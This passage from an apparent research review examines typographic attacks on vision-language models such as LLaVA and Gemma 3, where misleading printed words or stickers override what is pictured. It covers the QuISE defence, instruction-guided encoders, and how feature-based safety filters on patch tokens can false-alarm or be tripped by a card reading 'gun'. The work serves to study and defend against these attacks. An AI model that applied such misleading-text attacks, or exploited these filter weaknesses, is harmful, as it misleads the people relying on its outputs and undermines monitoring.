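All four LLaVA models use OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels as their encoder. The 34-billion-parameter LLaVA does far better than this encoder, which scores 34 per cent when it classifies the same photographs by itself. The patch tokens must therefore contain information that CLIP's final comparison with captions does not use. They may preserve the object well enough for a good language model to recognize it, or the language model may recognize that the word is on a note and choose the other option.

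Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the smaller LLaVA and Gemma 3 models are vulnerable because of weak vision encoders, especially OpenAI's. This can't explain Gemma 3 4B, which uses SigLIP. On their own, the SigLIP models that Google trained on its WebLI collection score 81 to 90 per cent in the same test, well above Gemma 3 4B's 58 per cent. Replacing LLaVA's encoder with a more robust one didn't clearly help, and it lowered the model's general performance. A robust encoder is evidently not enough if the language model gives too much weight to writing in the image.

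In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) found that the problem persisted in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B. On 600 image-question pairs, misleading text lowered average accuracy from 88.9 to 57.1 per cent. Changing how the text looked, for example by blurring, rotating or shrinking it, raised accuracy only to 64.6 per cent. Changing or removing its meaning, for example by replacing "pen" with "object" or deleting the text, raised accuracy to 86.6 per cent. Deleting the text also removes its appearance, so the comparison doesn't isolate meaning perfectly.

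The effect also depends on the question. When Lu and colleagues replaced the misleading text with words irrelevant to the question, it made little difference to accuracy whether those words fitted the image. When the replacement was relevant to the question, accuracy was 10 to 12 points higher if the words agreed with the image than if they didn't. An encoder like LLaVA's produces the same tokens whatever the user asks, so the relation between the writing and the question can matter only in the language model. Cross-format features in the encoder may contribute to these errors, but they can't fully explain them.

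*QuISE* uses this observation in a defence that needs no access to the model's internals. The multimodal model first identifies text that might affect its answer. The method then makes two copies of the image, replacing that text with different irrelevant words in each. If both copies lead to the same valid answer, the method adopts it. Otherwise, it keeps the original answer. Across four models, it corrected 68 to 75 per cent of the errors the attacks had caused and made about 1 per cent of the correct answers wrong. For a question about what a street sign says, the two copies would normally lead to different answers, so the method would keep the original reading.

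Another approach gives the encoder an instruction along with the image. The encoder in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) can embed either the object in a picture or a class name printed over it, depending on the instruction. The choice between word and object could then happen before the language model receives any visual tokens.

The errors matter more when a model acts on its answers. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) applies the attack to household robots, using printed stickers on physical objects. A robot that confuses a label with an object could pick up the wrong thing.

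### One place to watch or edit a concept

Cross-format features help a language model that has to learn from limited data. If the model learns from photographs that the direction $W d_{\text{dog}}$ means a dog, and a pet-food logo adds the same direction, the model can recognize the dog in the logo even if it saw no such logos while learning to use images. The same should hold for road signs with symbols and for brands that appear as either a logo or a name.

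Shared features could simplify monitoring. A filter for weapons might check one feature that responds to a photographed gun, a drawn gun and the word "gun", instead of three features. But the filter would have to check all 576 patch tokens. If each token had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent and the errors were independent, 44 per cent of harmless images would trigger the filter. Errors on neighbouring patches tend to coincide, which would lower this figure, but the threshold would still have to be much stricter than for a single class token. Anyone could also trigger the filter by holding up a card with the word "gun" on it.

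Suppressing a feature may not remove its concept, because other features can also represent it. In Gemma 3, Yang and colleagues often saw many near-duplicate visual features fire together, so switching off one may change little. When a feature does respond to a concept in several formats, removing it affects all of them. An operator who suppresses a brand's feature to keep advertising out of image descriptions may also prevent the model from reading the brand's name on a medicine box.

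The projector can also pass unwanted associations from CLIP to the language model. One neuron in OpenAI's CLIP, for example, links Islam with terrorism. If a CLIP feature makes the same link, the projector includes it in the language model's input.

The language model can add its own associations. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 89 of 100 photographs of clouds activated a layer-12 feature described as "Terms related to cloud computing and infrastructure". The likely link is the word "cloud", which has both meanings, although the word need not appear in the picture. The description may also be too narrow, and the feature may respond to "cloud" in any sense. In Gemma 3, a picture of Mars activated features for space shuttles, although no shuttle was in view. Researchers therefore have to examine both the encoder's features and the language model's to find the source of an unwanted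 association.

### Which models the findings cover

The results for OpenAI's CLIP apply most directly to LLaVA 1.5 and 1.6, which use its ViT-L/14 encoder. Gemma 3 uses SigLIP, so a feature found in CLIP won't necessarily have a counterpart there. Other open models may use either encoder or one trained differently, so a model's documentation has to be checked to see which results are relevant. All the multimodal models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for the strongest models of late 2026.

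The reasons for expecting cross-format features also apply to SigLIP, which, like CLIP, learns to match images with captions. Sparse autoencoders work about equally well on both encoders as measured by monosemanticity score, though that score is a poor indicator of cross-format features. With an expansion factor of 4, the highest score Pach and colleagues found was 0.88 for SigLIP and 0.89 for CLIP.

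Resistance to misleading words differs more between the encoders, and it seems to depend more on the training data than on the type of encoder. When Westerhoff and colleagues compared models trained on the same collection, SigLIP averaged 75.8 per cent and CLIP averaged 69.0 per cent. CLIP models of one size, ViT-B/16, ranged from 40 to 92 per cent depending on their training data.

Pooling can also weaken a feature before it reaches the language model. Gemma 3 resizes every image to 896 × 896 pixels, which gives 4,096 patches, and pools them into 256 visual tokens, or 16 patches per token. If the pooling is a plain average, and a feature responds to a small word with an activation of 8 in two of the 16 patches and 0 in the rest, its activation in the token is only 1. An autoencoder trained on the separate patches would therefore show a stronger response to the word than the language model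 receives.
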